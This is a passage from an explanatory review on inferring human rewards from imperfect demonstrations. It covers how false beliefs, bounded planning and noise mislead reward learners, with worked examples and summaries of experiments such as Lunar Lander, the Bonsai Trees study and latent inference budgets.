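A person's mistakes need not make the inferred reward less accurate if the learner knows how the person makes them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated demonstrators, since nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. They took the calculation a rational agent uses to value its actions and changed one part at a time, producing demonstrators who were, for example, short-sighted, too optimistic or especially averse to losses.

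In 20 random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, a learner with the correct model of the human often learned more from an irrational demonstrator than from a rational one. When the learner observed 30 actions and each kind of irrationality was at its best setting, this was true of every kind except the one based on loss aversion.

The best behaviour may be the same for many reward functions, so observing it may not reveal which one a person has. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. Identifying the reward function with certainty would have required 1.39 units of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied 0.70 and the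 far-sighted driver's supplied 0.004.

The walkway works in a similar way. If the learner knows that a visitor has not heard about it, a step up raises the learner's belief in the coffee to 85%, and a step right does the same for the sofa. If the visitor had known about the walkway, neither step would have raised that belief above about 72%.

When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator regardless of the truth, the results could be worse than if the learner had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. The harm was much greater than the differences in results between kinds of irrationality. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond its planning horizon. The learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

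However, an approximately correct model was often enough. A learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree usually still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, who ask what can be guaranteed for every possible reward function, because Chan and colleagues averaged over a small set of rewards, none of which had the huge cancelling terms that make a slight error disastrous.

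### Doing without a model of the person

Some recent methods try to avoid specifying how people choose. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is known. This method requires people to behave in new tasks as they did in the training tasks.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the human model with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator might miss. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, and the true reward function stays in it if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a learner based on a Boltzmann-type model remains wrong by a fixed amount, while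 the guaranteed error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. Their experiments used a grid world and the fine-tuning of language models.

On the walkway, this approach would prevent the false certainty. A coffee-seeker who goes up and then acts optimally from there gets a value of 6.56 instead of 7.29, a shortfall of 10%. With a limit of 10%, the learner would not rule out either coffee or the sofa, however many visitors it watched.

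Mistakes lose more reward in the hall, where a coffee-seeker who mixes up the two doors gets nothing instead of 9. A correct limit on the loss would therefore have to allow for losing everything, and such a limit would not rule out any reward function. Environments chosen for high regret often have this problem, because a wrong choice in them loses a lot of reward.

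## Acting on wrong beliefs about how the environment works

A person's internal dynamics model is their set of beliefs about how actions change the environment, such as whether a door will lock behind them. If T is the real dynamics and T̂ is the internal model, the person follows the Boltzmann rule using the values the actions would have if T̂ were true, but the environment responds according to T. Most reward learners set T̂ equal to T.

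Suppose a room has two exits. A corridor always leads to goal B. A newly installed portal leads to goal A nine times out of ten and otherwise to nothing. The person values A at 10 and B at 6, but thinks the portal works only half the time. The portal's expected value is 9, but the person estimates it at 5, so they take the corridor, which is worth 6.

The learner knows the portal's true success rate, assumes β is 1, and gives equal probability to two hypotheses. One is true, and under the other, A is worth 6 and B is worth 10.

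| What the learner assumes the person believes | Probability of choosing B if A is worth 10 and B 6 | Probability of choosing B if A is worth 6 and B 10 | Belief in the rival after one choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The portal works 90% of the time | 0.047 | 0.990 | 95% |
| The portal works 50% of the time | 0.731 | 0.999 | 58% |

If the person takes the corridor three times, a learner that assumes the person knows the true rate will put the odds in favour of the rival hypothesis at about 9,100 to 1. A learner that models the person's real beliefs will put them at only 2.6 to 1. This second learner will also get the answer right eventually, because the person tries the portal 27% of the time and someone with the rival values almost never would.

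Small mistakes about how often the portal works do less damage. The person prefers the portal as long as they think it works more than 60% of the time. With these two hypotheses, a learner that assumes the person knows the true rate favors the wrong hypothesis in the long run only if the person's estimate is below about 56%.

### Telling a false belief from noise or a different goal

A person who knows the true rate but chooses erratically would take the corridor about once in 21 choices, and three times in a row about once in 9,400. If both goals are worth twice as much, the erratic person takes the corridor only once in 400 choices, while the person who distrusts the portal takes the corridor 88% of the time, up from 73%, because doubling the values also doubles B's apparent advantage.

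Raising the stakes doesn't help the learner distinguish a false belief from a real preference for B, because a person with either one then chooses B more reliably. To tell them apart, the learner needs to change the dynamics in a way the person can see. If an open door to A replaces the portal, a person with the true values goes through the door 98% of the time, and a person with the rival's values does so 2% of the time.

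With B fixed at 6, a learner that can give A any value, instead of choosing between two hypotheses, will conclude from many choices that A is worth about 5.6 rather than 10. The person believes the success rate is 0.5, so they value the attempt at 0.5 × 10 = 5. The learner assumes they believe it is 0.9, and 0.9 × 5.6 is also about 5. Choices at the portal depend only on the product of the believed success rate and the value of A, so the wrong reward fits them perfectly, as it did on the walkway.

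### Learning the beliefs first

If the learner already knows that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, it can infer the demonstrator's belief about the portal from the same choices. Someone who takes the corridor 73% of the time must value the portal at 1 less than the corridor, and so must think the portal works half the time. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into a general method called inverse soft Q-learning. The method infers a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the reward is unknown.

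The usual way to learn dynamics is to record many examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, and fit a model to them. This recovers what the environment does, not what the person expected it to do. The expected outcome may never have happened, so the only trace of it is the action the person chose. Reddy and colleagues therefore look for beliefs under which the recorded actions would have been sensible. For each training task i, they assume that the person's values satisfy

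Q_i(s, a) = average over s′ from T̂ of [ R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′) ]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp Q_i(s, a)

V_i stands in for the value of the best action and allows for the person's own future randomness. It is "soft" because it blends all the actions instead of taking the maximum. β is fixed at 1 here. The algorithm then adjusts a separate Q_i for each task and a single T̂ shared by all of them, to minimise

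− Σ log P(recorded actions) + (ρ/2) × Σ (left side − right side of the first equation)²

The first term rewards a good fit to the actions. The second, weighted by ρ, keeps the fitted values consistent with some set of beliefs about the dynamics.

With only one training task, too many beliefs could explain a person's choices. A person who keeps missing a target might think that every button leads straight to it, which would make any button a reasonable choice. Adding a task with a different target undermines this explanation, because the same beliefs must also explain the person's choices in that task.

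A person's behavior in one task gives too little information to determine their beliefs about how the environment works. Reddy and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid (49 states) with four buttons. A complete set of beliefs about where each button leads from each square contains 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. Even perfect knowledge of how often the person presses each button from each square in one task supplies only 49 × 3 = 147. The researchers also tried assuming that the person always expects a button to do what one of the four buttons really does. That reduces the unknowns to 588, which four sufficiently different tasks could in principle determine.

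The simulated users had scrambled buttons, so "left" might move them down, but they planned almost perfectly for the buttons they thought they had. The recovered beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The restriction helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square. In a continuous version, another simulated user thought the arrow keys set velocity when they actually set acceleration, so it kept swinging past the target. The algorithm correctly recovered this user's belief that inertia does not exist.

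Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on the simulated user with uniformly scrambled buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn a useful reward. The same algorithm succeeded once it used the user's recovered beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues also compared their method with simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD), which Herman and colleagues introduced in 2016. SERD was meant to reduce the data IRL needs by learning the real dynamics from the demonstrator's actions as well as from the observed transitions. Its equations include the demonstrator's beliefs, but Herman and colleagues set these equal to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues let the beliefs differ and had the algorithm infer them together with the reward. This did better than random but much worse than their own method, which learns the beliefs first.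 They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and much of the difference presumably comes from the extra information their method gets from tasks with known rewards.

The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the learner collects demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot and still finds it unintuitive, but it is less reasonable for someone in a maze they have never seen. Suppose the person at the portal started out thinking every success rate equally likely, which gives an estimate of 50%. A single successful trip would raise the estimate to 67% and make the portal the better choice. But a person who always takes the corridor never makes that trip, so their false belief can persist.

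### Twelve people and a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues also recruited 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, the game in which Hong and colleagues later found that players misjudged gravity. The players learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 rounds, and then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The game's physics has no simple formula, which made the players' beliefs about it hard to describe. The researchers therefore drew 100 random settings of seven parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for the mixture of settings that best explained the players' actions.

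Without assistance, people played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The settings that best explained their actions had a slower game speed, which makes forces smaller and movement more gradual. When a player pressed a button, the assistance program used these settings to predict where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game.

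| Measure | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I understood how to complete the task" | 6.42 | 6.75 |

The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Players also landed successfully more often and crashed less often with assistance (p < 0.0001 for both).

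The unassisted players knew the goal and knew they were crashing, but on average they still leaned slightly towards agreeing that they understood the physics. Asking demonstrators whether they understand the environment might therefore fail to identify those whose demonstrations would mislead a learner.

The players also seem to have made much the same misjudgement as one another, as the visitors to the walkway did. The program that assisted each player used a model based on data from earlier players, and when the researchers later fitted a model to that player's own unassisted rounds, the two models matched.

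It is less clear that the error was a false belief. The fitted model could only describe mistakes as mistakes about physics, so a player who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly would also appear to believe the game was slower. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which would help someone with slow reactions too. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding. Their study does show that the wrong physics explains these players' actions better than the right physics, but it did not try to infer what any player wanted.

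### False beliefs about motion

Predictions are better evidence of what people believe than actions are, because slow reactions don't affect them. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, *Naive beliefs in "sophisticated" subjects*, on how people think projectiles move. People's judgements were closer to the pre-Newtonian theory of impetus than to Newton's laws, and they tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. This finding was the basis for the simulated user who kept swinging past the target. A learner that assumed such a person understood inertia would have to explain the overshooting by the reward, for example by inferring that there was something valuable on the far side of the target.

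People also act on false beliefs about how the controls work when the controls keep changing. Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, had 15 people use a joystick to reach a spot in virtual reality that had been visible for only a second. On some trials the joystick mostly set their speed, and on others it mostly set their acceleration, so that they kept sliding, as on ice. Nobody told the participants about these changes or how close they had come to the target. Each did about 10 practice trials and then about 1,450 real ones.

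The participants adapted only partly to slippery controls, and travelled further for a given target when the controls were more slippery. The correlation between slipperiness and the error in distance was 0.36 when they could see the ground moving and 0.52 when they sat in the dark and felt only the motion of their seat. Random noise would not produce such a correlation. An observer who did not know where the target was, and who assumed that the participants understood the controls, would have placed it too far away on the slippery trials.

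To explain the errors, Stavropoulos and colleagues estimated how slippery each participant thought the controls were on each trial. These estimates were closer to the middle of the range than the true values were. When the researchers used them to reconstruct where participants thought they had stopped, the believed stopping points no longer depended on how slippery the controls were. This is partly because the researchers chose the estimates to bring those points together. But a simpler model, in which people ignored changes in slipperiness altogether, did much worse when the ground was visible, though about as well in the dark.

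People can also cope with changing controls better than this experiment suggests. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, participants steered a sled along a track to a remembered target while the strength of the steering varied. They hit the target in 75% of trials, and their average error was within a few millimetres of zero whether the strength was constant, drifted or jumped at random. Opposite errors for strong and weak steering could cancel out in that average, but the hit rate shows that unpredictable dynamics need not ruin performance.

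### Fitting beliefs and costs to people's paths

Neuroscientists have developed their own methods for inferring beliefs and rewards together, called inverse rational control. Here, a rational agent does what is best according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced the approach to explain how animals forage when they can observe only part of their environment. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended it to continuous movement. That method trains artificial agents to act well under many combinations of beliefs and rewards, then looks for the combination that best explains the observed behaviour. It recovered the right combination for a simulated agent whose beliefs and rewards the researchers had chosen.

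People's true beliefs are not known, so the inferred beliefs cannot be checked against them. Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, applied the method to 14 autistic and 25 non-autistic people who steered towards briefly visible targets in virtual reality. They inferred how strongly each person thought the joystick moved and turned them, how uncertain the person was about this, and how effortful they found moving the joystick. The fitted models reproduced the participants' paths, including the more exaggerated curves of the autistic participants.

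The groups differed only slightly on any single measure, and by less than the uncertainty in it, but considering all the measures together separated them better. How strongly people thought the joystick turned them contributed most to the separation, and the effort of turning it also mattered. As in the portal problem, the same behaviour has two possible explanations, since a person may push the joystick hard because they think it has little effect or because pushing it takes them little effort. A model that includes both explanations can describe the behaviour well while leaving considerable doubt about how much each contributes.

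### Misreading a question about value

The closest parallel to a designed environment comes from experimental economics, where researchers have long used procedures meant to reveal what something is worth to people. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a seller states the lowest price they would accept, and then a random draw sets the actual price. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the seller sells at that price, and otherwise they keep the item. The stated price affects only whether the sale goes ahead, so sellers do best by stating exactly what the item is worth to them.

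Suppose the item is a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $4. The seller should ask for $2. But a seller who thinks they will receive the price they state, as in a first-price auction, would expect to earn the most by asking for $3, because asking for x would earn an extra x − 2 dollars with probability (4 − x)/4. An observer who assumes that the seller understood the rules will conclude that the card is worth $3 to the seller. The mistake costs the seller only about 12 cents on average, so their earnings would give them little reason to correct it.

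In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tested a simple procedure for measuring people's preferences. Unlike most researchers who study human demonstrators, they knew the participants' true preference in advance, so they could tell that the procedure failed to measure it. They attribute the failure to participants who misunderstood what game they were playing, and warn that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences.

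Researchers dispute exactly what people misunderstand. Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, reasoned that if people confuse the mechanism with a first-price auction, they should do so more often when distracted, but found no evidence of that confusion. A learner that knows people misunderstand an environment could therefore still correct for the wrong misunderstanding.

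People can misunderstand how an environment works even when its rules are very simple. In an experiment by Plott and co-authors, two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closer to two-thirds of the average. With two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is always at least as good as any other choice. Most people choose something else. The experiment indicated that they had not understood the game, whereas researchers had previously taken such choices as a sign that people cannot think strategically.

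### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Rawat and Rust point out that economists, too, can identify beliefs when the reward is not in doubt. For example, a professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game. Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances of winning, and they argue that distorted beliefs make servers play suboptimally. If so, even years of practice at a familiar task do not guarantee accurate beliefs.

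When the reward is also unknown, some algorithms work directly from recorded transitions without specifying the dynamics. Rawat and Rust note that these "model-free" methods still implicitly assume that people's beliefs match the real dynamics. They also find relatively little work on whether people act suboptimally because they can't optimise or because they hold wrong beliefs.

A theoretical result about artificial agents shows why that is hard to settle. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of a set standard on some goals, one can always construct different dynamics under which the same behaviour would meet it. The result does not concern people, but it gives a reason for caution about *Lunar Lander*, where the players' actions looked competent under the dynamics of a slower game.

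An observer can learn more if different observable conditions affect beliefs, preferences and effort separately. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who must spend effort to learn about their options and may start with incorrect beliefs. Their choices depend on two components of utility and on the cost of attention, each of which varies with its own observable condition. In a benchmark case without hidden differences in taste, an observer can recover one utility component and the cost of attention without knowing the initial beliefs. Without that knowledge, the paper identifies only some features of the other component. An observer who recovers both utility components and the cost of attention can also recover the initial beliefs, even if they are wrong.

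Varying one thing at a time would help at the portal too. Suppose the learner adds a known bonus of 2 to goal A, on the same scale as the person's other rewards. The log odds of choosing the portal rise by 2β times the success rate the person believes it has. Adding the bonus to B instead lowers them by 2β, because the corridor always works. The size of the first change divided by the size of the second is the believed success rate, 0.5. The learner doesn't need to know β or what either goal is worth. But the person has to understand the bonuses, and Cason and Plott's participants misunderstood a procedure that was hardly more complicated.

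## Planning only part of the way in a new task

A person can know every rule of an environment and still choose badly, because working out the consequences of each choice takes effort. With two options at each step, there are 256 possible sequences of eight moves, and few people compare them all. Instead, people look only a few steps ahead, stop considering sequences that start badly, or ignore some details of the environment. Bounded planning is the term for all of these shortcuts.

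Suppose a corridor forks, with a goal worth 3 two steps down the left branch and a goal worth 10 six steps down the right. Nobody can turn back, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left branch is worth 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and the right branch 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, so a person who plans all the way goes right. A person who looks only four steps ahead and counts everything beyond that as zero goes left. A learner that assumes full planning and no mistakes infers from this choice that the far goal is worth less than 3 / 0.9⁴, or about 4.6.

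Allowing for random mistakes makes the error worse in the long run. With β at 1, the four-step planner compares 2.7 with 0 and goes left 94% of the time. A learner that assumes full planning with the same β can match that frequency only by setting the far goal's value to zero. After enough choices, it will assign a probability near 1 to the hypothesis that the person does not care about the goal they value most.

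### Short plans and wrong rules

A person who wrongly thinks the right branch has a locked door also goes left. So does a person who plans perfectly but values the far goal at only 4. Two changes would separate these people from the four-step planner. The first moves the far goal to four steps away and raises the near goal's value to 5. The second keeps the original layout and shows the person that the door opens.

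| Person | Original layout | Far goal closer, near goal worth 5 | Original layout, after seeing the door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks four steps ahead, values the far goal at 10 | Left | Right | Left |
| Thinks the door is locked, values the far goal at 10 | Left | Left | Right |
| Has no false beliefs, plans fully, values the far goal at 4 | Left | Left | Left |

Moving the far goal closer without also raising the near goal's value would not be enough, because a person who values the far goal at 4 would prefer the far goal too (2.9 against 2.7). The learner also has to show the rule without showing the route, because the four-step planner might switch to the far goal as well after watching someone walk all the way there.

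These tests work because the planner's horizon is sharp. A person may instead stop planning ahead with a fixed probability at each step, say 20%. Distant rewards then count for less, exactly as they would if the person discounted the future by an extra 20% per step or believed that each step had a 20% chance of ending the walk. All three kinds of people make the same choices in every layout. Assuring them that the walk never ends early would change only the choices of people who believed it might, and nothing in this set-up distinguishes people who stop planning from people who discount more.

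### Losses that stop a search

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested for both a general tendency to stop planning early and an extra tendency to stop after a large loss. They showed 46 people six boxes on a screen. From each box, participants could press one of two buttons, each of which always led to the same other box. Before any money was involved, they practised until they could reach a target box within a set number of moves in 9 out of 10 attempts. They therefore knew well where the buttons led, and most of their later mistakes had other causes.

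Each move then won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence, except for a few that lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The participants had to make between two and eight moves and collect as much as possible. A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of people's choices. The best model, which included both kinds of stopping, predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

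In the groups that could lose 70 or 100 pence, this habit cost people money, because some of the losses led to large gains. These groups stopped as readily as the group that lost no money by stopping. People also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not explain the stopping.

One comparison directly shows a limit on how far ahead people search. People could accept a large loss to reach the bigger gain that followed when a problem had only three moves, but they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The rules and payoffs were the same, so neither a false belief about the boxes nor a dislike of the loss explains the difference.

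An obvious way to measure how much someone wants coffee is to put a toll in front of it. These results suggest that some people will not plan past the toll, so a learner that assumes full planning will underestimate how much they want the coffee. The problem could be worse in an unfamiliar building, because visitors would not have had the training these participants had.

The best model also included an attraction to boxes that had usually led to rewards. With one move left, people chose to lose 20 pence rather than gain 20 about 40% of the time, apparently because the losing move usually led to a gain of 140. If a learner changes the maze between demonstrations, people might similarly be drawn to places that led to rewards in earlier mazes. The evidence for this attraction is weaker, because *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* found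 the same stopping after large losses but no strong attraction to particular states.

### Practice and first encounters

People plan further ahead as they get to know a task. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play a game against a computer over five sessions. The players took turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row won. The researchers fitted a model that searches a tree of possible moves and sometimes overlooks patterns on the board.

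Players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their chance of overlooking a pattern fell by about one percentage point. Over the five sessions, they gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found both trends in 1,000 users of a mobile app as well.

At the fork, a person whose planning horizon grows from four steps to six will switch from the near goal to the far one. A learner that assumes full planning throughout would infer that the person's preference had changed, or would average the two periods and misjudge both. Giving people more time would not necessarily help. When van Opheusden and colleagues raised the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move, another 30 players planned more deeply but overlooked more, and they played no better.

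The estimated depths, mostly four to six moves, are less reliable than the trend. The model often keeps searching after its choice of move has stopped changing, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. Earlier studies and the players' own accounts also suggest shallower planning.

The best evidence on people who have never played a game before comes from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 302 people played each other at 40 new board games and tic-tac-toe, and nobody played the same game twice. The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with a model that looks one move ahead and scores each option by how much it helps the player and blocks the opponent. On average, this model gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that a model searching about five moves ahead gave them, and about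 twice the probability of a random choice.

The deeper model also used a more elaborate scoring rule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Deeper search did about as well as the one-step model late in the game, when fewer moves were left to consider. The one-step model fitted worst in some of the oddest games, such as those where completing a line loses. All the games were variations on a familiar type, so people may behave differently in a truly unfamiliar environment.

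Someone who looks only one step ahead at the fork sees neither goal, so they must choose a branch by a rule of thumb, such as heading toward the bigger prize. If the corridor to that prize first leads away from it, someone using this rule will go the wrong way, however well they know the layout. A learner must therefore account for the rule of thumb as well as the planning depth.

### Leaving things out of the picture

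People also save effort by planning with a simplified version of the task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define the value of a simplified picture c as

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the picture, U is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of obstacles or other causes and effects in the picture. If each extra step lowers U by 1, a wall is worth keeping in mind when forgetting it would cause a three-step detour, but not when it is in a corner the person has no reason to visit.

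To test this, the researchers gave 161 people twelve new mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view, and asked afterwards how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles they should include according to the theory. In a further experiment, 78 people had to remember which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The theory predicted their memory better than any of ten alternatives, even though some of the relevant obstacles were far from the best route.

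Planning as if a wall weren't there is mathematically the same as planning with the wrong dynamics, so this kind of bounded planning is hard to distinguish from a false belief. But a person who left the wall out might still point to it if asked, and might include it when heading for a different goal. Reddy and colleagues' method for learning people's beliefs assumes the same beliefs in every task, so it could not capture a mental model that changes with the goal.

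The mazes were new, but every obstacle worked in the same familiar way, by blocking the path. The theory also defines the best picture by how well the resulting plan works in the real task, which a newcomer does not know in advance. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good picture. Someone who mistook the moving walkway for ordinary floor would have no reason to include it in their picture.

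How far people plan also depends on the task. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tracked people's mouse use to see what they considered while planning. People adapted their strategies broadly as predicted by a model of how best to use limited thinking, and no single rule of thumb described them all. They also departed from the model in systematic ways that the researchers could not fully explain. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, which estimated planning depth separately from random error, people planned more deeply when they had more steps to take, and older adults planned about 0.3 steps less deeply than younger ones.

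A learner therefore cannot measure someone's planning depth in one environment and assume it holds in the next. In an unfamiliar layout, people also have to guess where further planning would help. A learner could at least check how far ahead people plan on puzzles with a known goal. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used a phone game that would suit this. Players trace a path that collects every gem without crossing the same point twice. They can solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem, but others require a plan that covers up to eight gems.

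### Inferring the goal and the planning together

The Boltzmann model cannot represent how hard a plan is to find. Two mazes may have equally good routes to the same goal, one obvious and the other well hidden, and the model predicts the same behaviour in both. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, therefore give the demonstrator a budget b, which is the number of steps for which the search runs. The learner does not know b, so it averages over the possibilities:

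P(a | s, R) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

The method infers the distribution of budgets together with the reward function. It uses searches that improve an answer step by step, so running the longest search also produces the results of all the shorter ones.

Suppose that at the fork the learner starts with even odds on whether the far goal is worth 10 or 4, and that β is 1. Each person has a fixed planning depth.

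| What the learner assumes | Belief in the value 4 after one left turn | After three left turns by the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plans all the way | 94% | 99.97% |
| Half of people look only four steps ahead | 61% | 55% |

The second learner becomes less sure with more data from this layout, because repeated left turns suggest a person with a short horizon, whose choices reveal nothing about the far goal. By contrast, in the layout with the far goal four steps away and the near goal worth 5, a single right turn would raise the belief that the far goal is worth 10 from 50% to 85% under either assumption.

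Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes with five simulated agents, whose search depths ranged from 1 to 20. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred the search depths almost perfectly, which suggests that its remaining errors came from the rewards it had inferred, and that a learner can misjudge what someone wants even with the right model of how they plan.

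The human data came from chess and from games in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out. In chess, the method inferred larger budgets for stronger players and slower games, as expected. But it predicted moves only about half a percentage point better than the closest competing methods. The goal of winning was also known from the start.

A person with a limited plan can also get stuck. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a plan until a random budget runs out, acts on the most promising partial plan and then searches again. In one maze, where each key opens a single door, the simulated demonstrator uses its first key to get closer to a blue gem, but its plan doesn't account for the two other keys needed to reach the gem. The paper's method still infers that the demonstrator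 wanted the blue gem.

In another maze, the demonstrator turns back to fetch a second key. The Boltzmann model continues to favour the wrong gem, because it can easily treat the retraced steps as noise. Unlike the fixed-horizon demonstrators that Chan and colleagues simulated, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner has a rough estimate of the distance to its goal, so it can move towards the goal before it has planned the full route.

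When eight people judged the goals behind ten such paths, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. These figures measure agreement with observers, who can be wrong. The researchers also collected 30 paths from each of five real demonstrators. Three-quarters of the way along a path, the method's top guess was right 79% of the time when the goal was one of three gems, and 73% of the time when it was one of five words to spell with blocks. They did not run the Boltzmann model on these paths, so the test does not show which would do better on real people.

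Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, deal with false beliefs and temptation. In one example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point. She may have given in to temptation, not known about the closer branch, preferred the one she visited or acted at random. The learner keeps all these explanations and weights them by how well they predict her path. If Alice had not planned as far ahead as the cafe, she would have had little reason to set off towards it, so the first part of her walk also helps to distinguish temptation from short planning.

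The researchers invented all the paths, and people took part only as judges. In one experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and take a long detour to the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the judges thought so too. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

Newer methods let planning depth vary within a single task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes one reward function and a state-dependent mix of policies that plan different numbers of steps ahead. Beyond the last planned step, each policy uses a learned estimate of future value instead of zero. At the fork, a four-step planner would therefore go right if its rough estimate put the right branch above 2.7. But a newcomer has no past outcomes in that environment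 from which to learn such an estimate. Also, if planning depth can differ freely from state to state, a short plan can explain almost any missed goal.

In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a short program that describes the demonstrator's subgoals, their order and any constraints on movement. It evaluates each candidate program by whether a limited planner following it would have produced the demonstration.

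A learner could also use evidence other than actions, such as gaze. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* estimated how many goals ahead people had planned by comparing the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals with where people looked before moving. At the fork, a person who never looks down the right branch may not have considered the far goal, or may already know they don't want it.

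## Whether unfamiliarity only adds noise

People make more mistakes when they have false beliefs or plan only a few steps ahead. A common reply is that a learner doesn't need to know which mistakes they make, because it can keep the Boltzmann rule and use a lower β in unfamiliar environments. This is appealing because it changes only one number, which most reward learners already contain.

The reply works only for mistakes of a certain kind. Under the Boltzmann rule, any two actions a and b satisfy

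log( P(a) / P(b) ) = β × ( Q(a) − Q(b) )

Mistakes that lose more reward are therefore less likely, and mistakes that lose the same amount are equally likely. The probability of a mistake also depends only on the current state, so having just made a mistake doesn't make someone more likely to repeat it. A person with an oversensitive joystick might err in roughly this way. But people can take extra care to avoid a serious mistake only if they know it would be serious, and someone who doesn't know that the doors in the hall lock behind them has no reason to be more careful there.

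β also can't represent errors that consistently go in one direction. On the hidden walkway, 85% of coffee-seekers go up, but no value of β lets the learner predict that more than 50% will. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), in discussing how to predict drivers, likewise points out that when people favour a worse action, the closest a noisy-rational model can get is to give every action the same probability.

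Lowering β weakens the misleading evidence from the walkway room, but that evidence still favors the sofa. If the learner sets β to 0.1 there, it needs about 77 visitors, instead of about 8, to become 99% sure of the sofa. If it also keeps β at 1 in the ordinary room, it can watch about twenty people in the walkway room for each person in the ordinary room before it favors the sofa in the long run, compared with about two before. However, the lower β discounts every visitor to the walkway room equally, including those who knew about the walkway.

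### What a wrong β costs

Even when errors are random, the learner has to get β roughly right. Suppose a person chooses between two doors. Under one hypothesis the left door is worth 1 more than the right, and under the other it is worth 1 less. Each choice multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis it supports by exp(β), which is 148 when β is 5 and 2.7 when β is 1.

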